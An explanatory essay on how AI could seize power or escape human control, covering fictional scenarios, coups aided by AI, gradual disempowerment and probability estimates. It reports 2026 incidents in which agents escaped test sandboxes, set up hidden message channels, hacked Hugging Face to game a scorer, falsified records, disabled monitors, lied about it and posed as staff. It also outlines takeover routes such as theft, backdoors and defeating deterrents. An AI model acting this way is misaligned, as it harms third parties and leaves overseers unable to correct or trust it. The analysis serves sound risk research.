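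Next the machine needs money, computers and allies. It could steal money by hacking. In 2022, thieves took about $624 million from the cryptocurrency network Ronin, and nobody noticed for six days. Hackers can also do physical damage. The Stuxnet virus wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection. AI agents can already find security flaws and break into real computer systems with little human help. A superintelligence could also earn money honestly, which would leave no victims looking for it, and use it to rent computers or pay people. The researcher Lukas Gloor, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, suggests that it could gain allies by sending copies of its code to governments with little to lose and promising to help them dominate the world.

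This stage doesn't require such fast progress, because the machine could gather resources for years. But the longer it takes, the more likely other companies are to have AIs capable enough to protect bank accounts and data centres from it. The machine can succeed only if the defenders are weaker than it is or mistake it for an ordinary customer.

In the final stage, resistance fails. Colossus reaches this stage by threatening people with weapons they built. Amadori and colleagues list other possibilities, including huge swarms of drones, cyberattacks that stop a country from retaliating, and missile defences good enough to make its nuclear weapons useless. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every missile an opponent has. This stage is the hardest for the machine. Some of the nine nuclear powers keep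 weapons on submarines so that no surprise attack can destroy their whole arsenal. The machine would have to outmatch all nine countries, and any rival AI on their side, before they could build something to stop it.

The stages also conflict. A sudden leap in capability helps the machine surprise people but leaves little time to build factories. Building them slowly gives rivals time to catch up and gives inspectors more to find.

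### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, people give the AI most of what it needs to seize power. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research, and China steals one of its models. OpenBrain's later systems develop long-term goals that nobody intended and realise they should make their successors loyal to themselves rather than to the company. Researchers then catch the latest system lying about work that could expose it, and the news leaks. The company and the Defense Department must decide whether to go back to a weaker model. China is only a few months behind, and the decision-makers would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

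In one ending they carry on. The AI cites the race with China as a reason to use it more widely, which the government already wanted to do. Officials and the armed forces come to rely on the AI, and its critics lose credibility. The United States builds robots very quickly because its superintelligence can run them so well. Once there are enough robots for the AI to do without people, it releases a biological weapon that kills everyone.

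In the other ending, the government merges the leading American projects, brings in outside researchers and switches to a kind of AI whose written reasoning humans can check. This produces an obedient superintelligence, which a committee of company leaders and officials uses to run the world, largely for the good, though most people have no more say than they do under Colossus.

The first ending makes the acquisition stage much easier to believe, because the AI doesn't have to steal an army or build a secret factory. But it assumes that nobody in government insists on keeping soldiers and factories that work without the AI, even after the researchers have caught it lying.

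The stated goal of *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario, found that the quantities it could measure had moved at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the scenario, but AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted.

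In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before, which moves the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It has since moved its forecasts earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that by late 2029 a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write software. He has now moved that date to mid-2028.

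The most important correction for a takeover is that the leading company has a smaller lead. The scenario puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, but the review found that the gap between the top American companies was more like zero to two months, which would give the leader much less time to act alone.

The grades cover business, technology and behaviour in 2025, before any takeover attempt in the story. They are a fair test of the story's speed, but not of whether an AI would hide its goals or defeat an army. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, admitted in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that each added detail makes a story less likely. He thinks the detail is worth having because it gives people specific claims to examine. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that someone asked in 1945 how nuclear weapons might cause a catastrophe would almost certainly have got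 the details wrong, but would have been right to worry.

### One machine or many?

Bostrom's story has a single AI far ahead of everything else. 80,000 Hours pairs it with one by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which many systems each pursue a measurable goal that only roughly matches what people want. For example, a police AI might reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them. People gradually lose the ability to correct these systems, which may take the remaining control by force once they have a good chance of winning. This version doesn't require a sudden leap or a clear leader, but it does require a large number of systems to turn on people at about the same time.

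The AI race is now so close that the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has written a scenario with several contenders. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two competitors trail OpenBrain by only one month.

Rival AIs might keep each other in check, or they might join forces, as the fictional computers Colossus and Guardian did. Suppose two equally strong AIs could fight over everything that people now control, and the fight would destroy a fifth of it. Each would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80 per cent, so each would get 40 per cent on average. If they split everything equally without fighting, each would get 50 per cent. Both would therefore do better by agreeing to a split that leaves people with nothing, unless people could offer one of them a better deal.

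Rival superintelligences might be able to cooperate to seize power. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker than the American one, and it agrees to cooperate in return for resources in distant space. Such a bargain could fail because each AI must trust the other not to take everything once people are out of the way, which would be hard if the other had just betrayed its makers.

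The number of AI systems can also be a misleading guide to the number of rivals. If a spy steals a misaligned model, the stolen copy is misaligned too. If both copies have the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, they have no reason to fight, because it doesn't matter which copy makes them. They would be rivals if each copy's goal was to be in charge itself.

Whether the attacker is one machine or thousands, a takeover requires AI to gain power and people to lose it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales asks what each of these means, and what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. He thinks philosophers are often badly placed to judge how likely a takeover is, but can help with these preliminary questions. For example, a country that lets an AI run its ports has given it power, but has lost little if it can quickly take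 them back. Rendall and colleagues cite Bales's paper when they say it remains uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with ours. If they didn't, it might gain a great deal of power without taking away any decisions we wanted to keep.

### Taking power for somebody else

A superintelligence could also help a president, a general or the head of an AI company seize power. People have staged coups out of ambition, greed, fear of prison and sincere belief that they were saving the country. The AI could help such a person without any ambition of its own, simply by obeying orders.

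Human helpers are less reliable. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days, partly because the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each refuses with probability r. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them obey is

(1 − r)²⁰

which is only 12 per cent when r is 10 per cent. If obedient AI systems replace 15 of the commanders, the probability rises to 59 per cent, and if they replace all 20 it is 100 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so one refusal may set off others or a show of unity may prevent any. Still, a plotter who doesn't need willing soldiers has lost one of the main reasons to hesitate.

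*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into systems, which would pass every security test and then act on that loyalty once the army was using them. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it for hacking, strategy and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over. A secret loyalty is probably the hardest danger to guard against, because the army might believe it controlled the systems until the day of the coup.

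These dangers are easy to overlook for people who accept what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. It holds that the first actor to build a superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else and be able to control the machine. People who expect extinction tend to accept the claim about power but not the one about control. Many who hold the dominance view hope that the United States and its allies will build a superintelligence first and then press other countries to accept limits on AI.

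But the government of a country that wins the race to superintelligence may not stay in power. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the superintelligence overthrows the government that paid for it. A single engineer might do this by leaving a backdoor in the system. Amadori and Miotti work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so they have an interest in showing that even the winner might regret the race. Even so, the doctrine's own assumptions imply that a small group in control of the superintelligence could ignore courts, elections and the army.

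Training an AI to do exactly what its operators say reduces the risk that it will seize power for itself, but makes it more useful for a coup. An AI that refused illegal orders, as the Alpha unit did, would be safer in this respect. Someone would still have to decide which orders it should refuse, and the people who run the project are in the best position to do so.

A takeover on behalf of a few people can also become a takeover by the AI alone. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and couldn't easily have people supervise it at the same time. A misaligned system could go along with the plot and then keep the power for itself.

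### What could stop a takeover?

Even a brilliant plan requires procurement and production, which take time. Rendall and colleagues report this objection from sceptics who doubt that superintelligence would transform the economy so fast, and it applies equally to armies. To go from 10,000 robots to about ten million, an AI would have to double their number ten times. That would take two and a half years if each doubling took three months, and ten years if each took a year. Either is far longer than a lead of one or two months.

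The machine could get around this by using existing weapons and institutions. Colossus doesn't have to build any missiles, and the AI in *AI 2027* gets the government to build the robots. But the first route requires access to weapons, and the second requires people to cooperate for as long as the work takes. The objection is therefore strong against scenarios in which a machine breaks out of a laboratory and conquers the world within weeks by itself, but much weaker against those in which governments willingly give it access or help.

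A reader who commented on the 80,000 Hours article argues that even a very intelligent machine would make mistakes, because knowledge comes from trying things out and nobody has any data on subjugating all of humanity. Human plotters have sometimes succeeded without a full rehearsal, and the machine could rehearse parts of its plan, such as breaking into a bank. But it couldn't learn from that how nine nuclear powers would react on the same day, and a failed attempt would put everyone on guard.

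Competition could also prevent a takeover. Some analysts think espionage would erase any lead, because a rival could steal the better AI. One reader argues that in a slow takeover, several AIs with different goals would have time to appear, and each would see the others as its greatest threat. They might fight one another, or one might attack people too early to stop them from building more AIs. The reader suspects that an AI fighting the rest of the world today would lose because, unlike people, it can't function without electricity.

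This is a good reason to prefer several roughly equal systems to one dominant system, provided that some of them are aligned with human interests. If all of them are misaligned, people can only watch, and the systems may gain more by sharing the world than by fighting over it. Close competition also makes misaligned systems more likely. In *AI 2027*, fear of China persuades officials to keep using an AI they have caught lying.

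A superintelligence would also face armies, courts and governments that don't want to lose power. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that we have thought of every method, but it doesn't show that a method exists, because some physical limits hold no matter how intelligent the attacker is.

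Countries might also attack a rival's data centres before the rival got too far ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would risk nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless, though either might if it could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The threat of attack would give anyone trying to rule the world another reason for secrecy. It would also make the race dangerous even if no superintelligence ever appeared, since a government could start a war because it wrongly believed its rival was about to win.

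Deterrence works best against an attacker from outside. A submarine captain can threaten to retaliate against a foreign country, but that threat is little use against an AI that already plans his navy's patrols, or against a president who orders such an AI to arrest the opposition. Much then depends on whether people still hold enough of the jobs that a takeover requires, and whether they would refuse to take part.

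## How could humans lose control without being attacked?

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), an apprentice uses his absent master's magic to make a broom fetch water from the river for a bath. The tub fills up, but he has forgotten the word that stops the broom. He splits it with an axe, and both halves fetch water. The house floods until the sorcerer comes home and sends the broom back to its corner. The broom causes the flood without any hostility toward the apprentice, by following an order he can't take back.

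In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground, alone in small rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. They have forgotten how to look after themselves, and nobody understands the Machine as a whole. When the music starts to sound wrong and the bathwater starts to stink, they complain to a committee and then get used to it. Eventually the system that repairs the Machine breaks down too, the Machine stops, and everyone who depends on it dies.

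*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control must also be able to change those goals. They must notice what is happening, decide what to do and act on it, with enough strength and time to deal with obstacles. The people and machines they rely on mustn't have goals that clash too badly with theirs. The apprentice can see the flood and knows what he wants, but nothing he does stops the broom. Forster's people have lost nearly all of this, including most of their desire for anything the Machine doesn't supply.

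People lose control in both stories, but no machine takes it over. Chin and colleagues argue that AI could likewise disrupt something people depend on without gaining control of anything itself. A system far less capable than a superintelligence could do this. But their definition also covers a farmer whose crop fails, so it is too broad to show what is special about AI.

### What counts as losing control?

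The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control more narrowly, as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition referred to "no clear path to regaining control". The new wording explicitly includes cases where control could be regained, if doing so would be extremely costly.

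Other definitions include much milder cases. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that would include a model cheating on a test.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. A Deviation causes some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. For example, a coding agent deleted a company's entire database after users had told it not to change anything, and an OpenAI agent bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

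Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty. In one scenario from the literature, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, which drastically slows hospitals and ports. People disconnect the systems, but the AI resists removal and recovery takes a long time. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

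Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They set the boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, adapted from a US government threshold for national-level disasters. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict. Because none fell below that boundary, they concluded that experts don't really mean Deviations when they talk about loss of control.

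Money is a poor measure of this. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate to measure how severe a scenario was and how hard it would be to stop, so a short, expensive disaster and a long, cheap one can end up in the same place on their scale. The scale would also show no loss in "The Machine Stops" until the Machine began to fail, although people had lost the ability to manage without it long before. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, but they warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say exactly when it happened.

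### Active and passive loss

In an active loss of control, an AI system works against the people overseeing it, for example by switching off a monitor or hiding what it has done. In a passive loss, people stop overseeing the system because they have come to rely on it. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both, while the International AI Safety Report concentrates on active loss.

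The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that an active loss of control requires a system that can undermine human control, tends to use that capability, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. In February 2026, the Report judged that agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. That judgement already looks dated, because within five months a large group of agents had kept up a joint effort for days.

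Humans could also lose control passively, without any such tendency in the machine. Suppose the doctors at a hospital check every treatment that an AI recommends. The recommendations are nearly always right, so the doctors start to skim them, and the hospital hires fewer doctors. If the doctors hand over a tenth of their remaining decisions each year, after 20 years they will make only 12 per cent of the decisions they made at the start. No single year's change looks drastic, and the younger doctors may never have learned to work without the system.

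Goethe's broom doesn't fit either description very well, because it neither hides anything nor lulls the apprentice into trusting it. Similarly, Stix and colleagues think an ordinary malfunction could trigger a loss of control even if researchers had solved misalignment.

The two forms can also combine. An AI could hide something much more easily in a hospital where nobody read its recommendations.

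### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how a whole civilisation could passively lose control. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, small disruptions from AI add up until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence what happens. This doesn't require a superintelligence that plots against anyone, or a sudden takeover by one machine. The argument starts from the idea that large institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them.

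Humans could lose control first in the economy. A company has to pay its workers enough to keep them and make things that people with wages want to buy. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages may fall, and people lose influence as both workers and customers. More business then takes place between companies whose machines need chips, electricity and data. A bakery might close because a data centre can pay more for electricity, even though nobody decided that people should have less bread.

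The state also needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which lets them put pressure on it. Suppose taxes on human work provide 80 per cent of a government's income. A strike by half the workforce would then cut that income by 40 per cent. If AI companies provided most of the income instead, and taxes on human work only 5 per cent, the same strike would cut it by 2.5 per cent. Elections might continue, but the government would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

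Culture has depended on people too, because an idea could spread only from one human mind to another. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out. If AI systems write most of what people read and also pass ideas to one another, ideas can spread whether or not they are good for anyone. A person whose closest companion is a chatbot may also be unwilling to support limits on AI.

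When people lose influence in one of these areas, it becomes harder for them to keep it in the others. Companies that have most of the money can lobby for rules that suit them, and news written by AI can make those rules seem sensible. People who object can't strike because they no longer have jobs. Competition keeps the process going, since a company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may fear losing a war if it keeps human officers.

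Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that people have a shrinking share of influence, though they may live better than ever. It could last for a long time and look like success. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer get what they need.

### Would people really lose their influence?

One objection is that people can have power without being useful. Governments court pensioners, who do no paid work, because they vote. But pensioners' votes count because working people, police officers and soldiers uphold the system in which they vote. States funded by oil are roughly comparable to a state funded by AI. Many of their rulers need little from their citizens and give them little say. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that good institutions,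 which arise partly because governments depend on their citizens, can outlast that dependence, at least for some decades. It also suggests that it matters a lot whether those institutions are in place beforehand.

Another objection is that AI that does what its users want could help them see the danger and deal with it. A voter could ask her AI adviser whether a new law would weaken her influence, and it could help her organise a campaign. This is a good reason for hope, but knowing about a problem often isn't enough to solve it. Fishing crews can know that they are emptying the sea, yet each crew still loses out if it alone stays in port. Countries did agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but giving up an economic or military advantage over rivals would be much harder.

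Humanity as a whole might also not lose control, since someone would still own the machines. Power might instead pass from most people to a few. On Kulveit's argument, though, even the owners may have little choice as long as they compete, because an owner who overrules a profitable system out of concern for the public loses ground to one who doesn't. A single ruler with no rivals could overrule his machines without losing ground. If someone seized power over the whole world, that might therefore end the gradual disempowerment that competition causes, though most people would be no better off.

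This argument is about incentives, and no society has yet gone through the process. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic papers and concluded that large-scale risks from AI tend to build up over time rather than arrive suddenly. However, they aimed only to describe existing research and did not assess whether the risks were plausible. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have, so that people can notice a decline while they can still reverse it.

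### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of AI agents escaping their overseers' control happened during a test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, and had reduced the usual safeguards to see what they could do. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that the company never intended to release. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some may have had no solution.

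OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave one another messages inside the company's research systems, and a way to get online. They then looked for answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. From 11 July they broke into its servers and obtained some private data and login details for other systems.

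METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent two staff to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three worked there for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

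The investigators read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Within a few hours, the agents had found a general method for obtaining the answers. But they had read a published paper about the test and believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating. According to OpenAI, the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

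Some agents did consider whether they should be doing this. One paused after reasoning that it shouldn't cause unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI uses this exchange to show how agents could take on goals from one another.

Human oversight also failed. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the agents' activity made an internal system fail. The people who handled the failure didn't know that agents were using the system to communicate, so they repaired it and the tests resumed. An alarm led to an investigation on 19 July, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI began stopping the tests, connected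 its agents to the attack the next day, isolated the experimental model and delayed some of its training.

The incident therefore involved both active and passive loss of control. The agents got around restrictions, and people didn't follow up on the signs that they were doing so.

### What the agents wanted

Nothing in these accounts requires a human-like motive. The agents were trying to get a good score. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents also tried to falsify records of their work, but Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to get their cheating past the scorer.

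The incident gives some support to the idea of instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group, even though the goal was only a test score. The support is limited because the test asked the agents to break into software. OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded some complex forms of cheating, so the agents may have been repeating what had worked before.

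The agents were not superintelligent. They got in one another's way, misunderstood the scorer and spent days on an attack that couldn't help them. They also depended on OpenAI's computers, and the company stopped the tests once it understood what was happening. Under the Safety Report's definition, this was not a loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. But for a time OpenAI had clearly lost the ability to direct the agents reliably, which is enough to meet the European definition.

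Stuart Russell uses the term in this weaker sense. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening and that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. He adds the next such events could easily occur in financial markets.

The published evidence has gaps. METR's investigation covered only one week, although agents had been leaving messages since May, and it relied on records that OpenAI supplied. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how well the company's safeguards had worked.

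### Later incidents

According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed their security or affected their websites. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their models got into real computer systems without permission. All three traced the problem to tests mistakenly left connected to the internet. A model in such a test doesn't have to escape from anything to reach a real system, and may treat that system as part of the test.

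The Lithuanian news article *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną* (tv3.lt) describes how two OpenAI agents interfered with the tools that monitor them in October 2026. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system had instructions not to send messages through the company's chat app. It took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, while copying code from a different project, another agent removed the tool that was monitoring it, then told the programmer it had not done so.

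The first agent made the kind of mistake an overly literal employee might make. The second agent's false statement is more worrying, but it could have been a lie or an error about its own work. OpenAI said it had no convincing explanation yet and was still trying to find out whether the models were following instructions too eagerly or had some tendency to avoid oversight. This shows how hard it can be to identify an active loss of control, since the monitor goes off under either explanation and the two differ mainly in what the agent would do next time.

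In another October case, the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly instructed them never to stop. About 40 agents probed the real website of Epoch AI, which runs the test that the problems supposedly came from, and some posed as staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents worked out that it was a copy and found their way back to the original. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post, relays this account from a report by the news site BleepingComputer. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm that.

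Like the unsolved tasks in ExploitGym, this experiment gave agents no legitimate way to succeed. The instruction never to stop also ruled out the most sensible option, which was to report that the problems didn't exist, so it is unsurprising that the agents kept going. But they chose for themselves to pose as staff and return to the real site, and an office worker might well set an impossible task by accident.

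On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a milder case, which Hindustan Times also covered. An agent had written programs that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

It is hard to tell from such reports how quickly the problem is growing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. The increase is small and came just after the Hugging Face attack had made people more likely to look for and report incidents. Many other incidents may have gone unnoticed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace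 with what AI can do. OpenAI's delay in July supports her argument, since the company already had some of the evidence it needed.

### Is losing control a catastrophe in itself?

Losing control of AI isn't always catastrophic. OpenAI temporarily lost control of some agents, and nobody died. Even an irreversible loss need not end in extinction or catastrophe, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), though it would probably lead to a worse future than people could have had otherwise. The risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum likewise stipulate that losing control is not in itself catastrophic. Some losses of control might even be good. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, points out that controlling others isn't always desirable, as slavery shows.

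A loss of control is dangerous mainly because it stops people from correcting mistakes. Suppose an AI that nobody can override runs a continent's food supply, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that it makes an error bad enough to starve millions. If people regain control after ten years, the chance of such an error in the meantime is about 10 per cent. If they regain it after a century, the chance is about 63 per cent. The risk is higher in the second case because people go longer without being able to intervene, even though the AI is no more hostile or careless.

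A permanent loss of control is harder to classify. People who can never again decide their own future have arguably suffered an existential catastrophe, however comfortable they are. Someone who cares only about health and happiness might disagree, but even that person has reason to worry about dependence. If people can't repair the machines that keep them comfortable, their comfort ends when the machines fail. Most of Forster's characters are content, but they die when their machine breaks down because they can no longer repair it as their ancestors could.

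## How likely are the scenarios thought to be, and does fiction sway the estimates?

Researchers can't estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, as insurers do with house fires, because there haven't been any. Instead, they split the question into smaller ones and combine the answers, or ask experts what they think.

### More steps, more routes

A detailed story becomes less likely with every condition it adds. Suppose a takeover requires five things: someone builds a superintelligence, it has a harmful goal, it hides that goal, it gets control of enough machines, and resistance fails. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is

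0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about 33 per cent, even though every step looks likely.

A catastrophe could also come about in several different ways, and this pushes the total up. If three independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, we avoid disaster only by escaping all three, so the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

or about 27 per cent.

Real routes are rarely independent. Suppose all three begin with someone building a misaligned superintelligence, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and each route then has an even chance of succeeding. Each still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the probability of at least one disaster is only 17.5 per cent, because the shared first step usually doesn't happen.

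One route to catastrophe can also make another more likely. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller harms weaken society until another event causes a collapse it can't recover from. Cyberattacks, for example, could do more damage in a country whose citizens no longer believed official warnings, so an analyst who assumed a healthy country would underestimate the danger there.

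### A fault tree

Engineers who study accidents at nuclear power plants draw fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes. Some branches meet at an AND gate, where every cause must be present, and others at an OR gate, where one is enough.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it can dominate the world. In their model, catastrophe requires six conditions: an AI can reach superintelligence this way, someone builds the first version, containment fails, humans fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on its goals.

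These conditions have many OR gates below them, where any one of several events is enough. For example, developers might build the first version to a new design or by copying a human brain. The goals can end up unsafe because nobody tries to make them safe, because the theory is wrong, because programmers misapply it, because an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. If each of these five had an independent 10 per cent chance, the probability of unsafe goals would be about 41 per cent. One step in a long chain can therefore be quite likely if it can happen in many ways.

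Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain. They label some of the gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether one failed safeguard would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If two independent safeguards each have an even chance of failing, the risk is 25 per cent if both must fail and 75 per cent if one failure is enough.

### Carlsmith's six premises

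In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability of each premise in his argument. He was working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. The argument concerns AIs that are very capable, make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Each percentage in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

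| What happens by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AIs | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
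| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Small changes to the probability of each step change the result a lot. Lowering each of the first five figures by ten percentage points reduces the result to just under 2 per cent, and raising each by ten points increases it to 12 per cent. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, his results ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also admits that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

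He warns that the method may give too low a number. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may not raise the probabilities of the later ones enough. They are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so dividing an argument into more premises tends to lower the overall probability. To check for this, he restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5 per cent, but by then he knew what answer to expect.

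Carlsmith has doubts in the other direction too. He sees the whole picture as one very specific way the future could go, and he suspects that most such visions turn out wrong. He also points out that he mostly discusses AI risk with friends and colleagues, who are far more worried about it than most people.

His figure covers AIs that take power for themselves, whatever they then do with people, but not coups by humans who use AI. To estimate the chance of extermination, one would have to multiply his figure by the probability that people die out once disempowered. RAND's study of the physical obstacles does not give that probability.

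### What would have to go right?

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead describe four ways humanity could survive. AI may never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, either because the science is too hard or because people ban the research. If very powerful AIs do appear, their goals may not lead them to destroy humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the ones whose goals do. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail.

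The table shows some of their examples. Each middle column gives the chance that one protection works if the protections to its left have failed.

| Imaginary forecaster | Science too hard | Research ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
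| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonably confident and put the risk at 5 per cent or more. Even someone who is 80 per cent sure that very powerful AI will never arrive must be at least 75 per cent sure that humanity would survive it to keep the total risk from exceeding 5 per cent. The preprint of their paper exaggerates one comparison by claiming that the optimist thinks survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does. That figure is the ratio of the pessimist's estimate of destruction to the optimist's. The optimist's estimate of survival is less than three times the pessimist's.

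The results also depend on the period and on what counts as survival. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, over which even tiny risks add up. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of any meaningful choice as failing to survive. But they would count humanity as surviving if AIs ruled politically while letting people run their private lives, so their estimate leaves out much of the seizure-of-power scenario.

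One protection can weaken another. In an example from the paper, a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city is unharmed, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the measure and destroys humanity. The chance of a ban therefore depends partly on how well other safeguards work.

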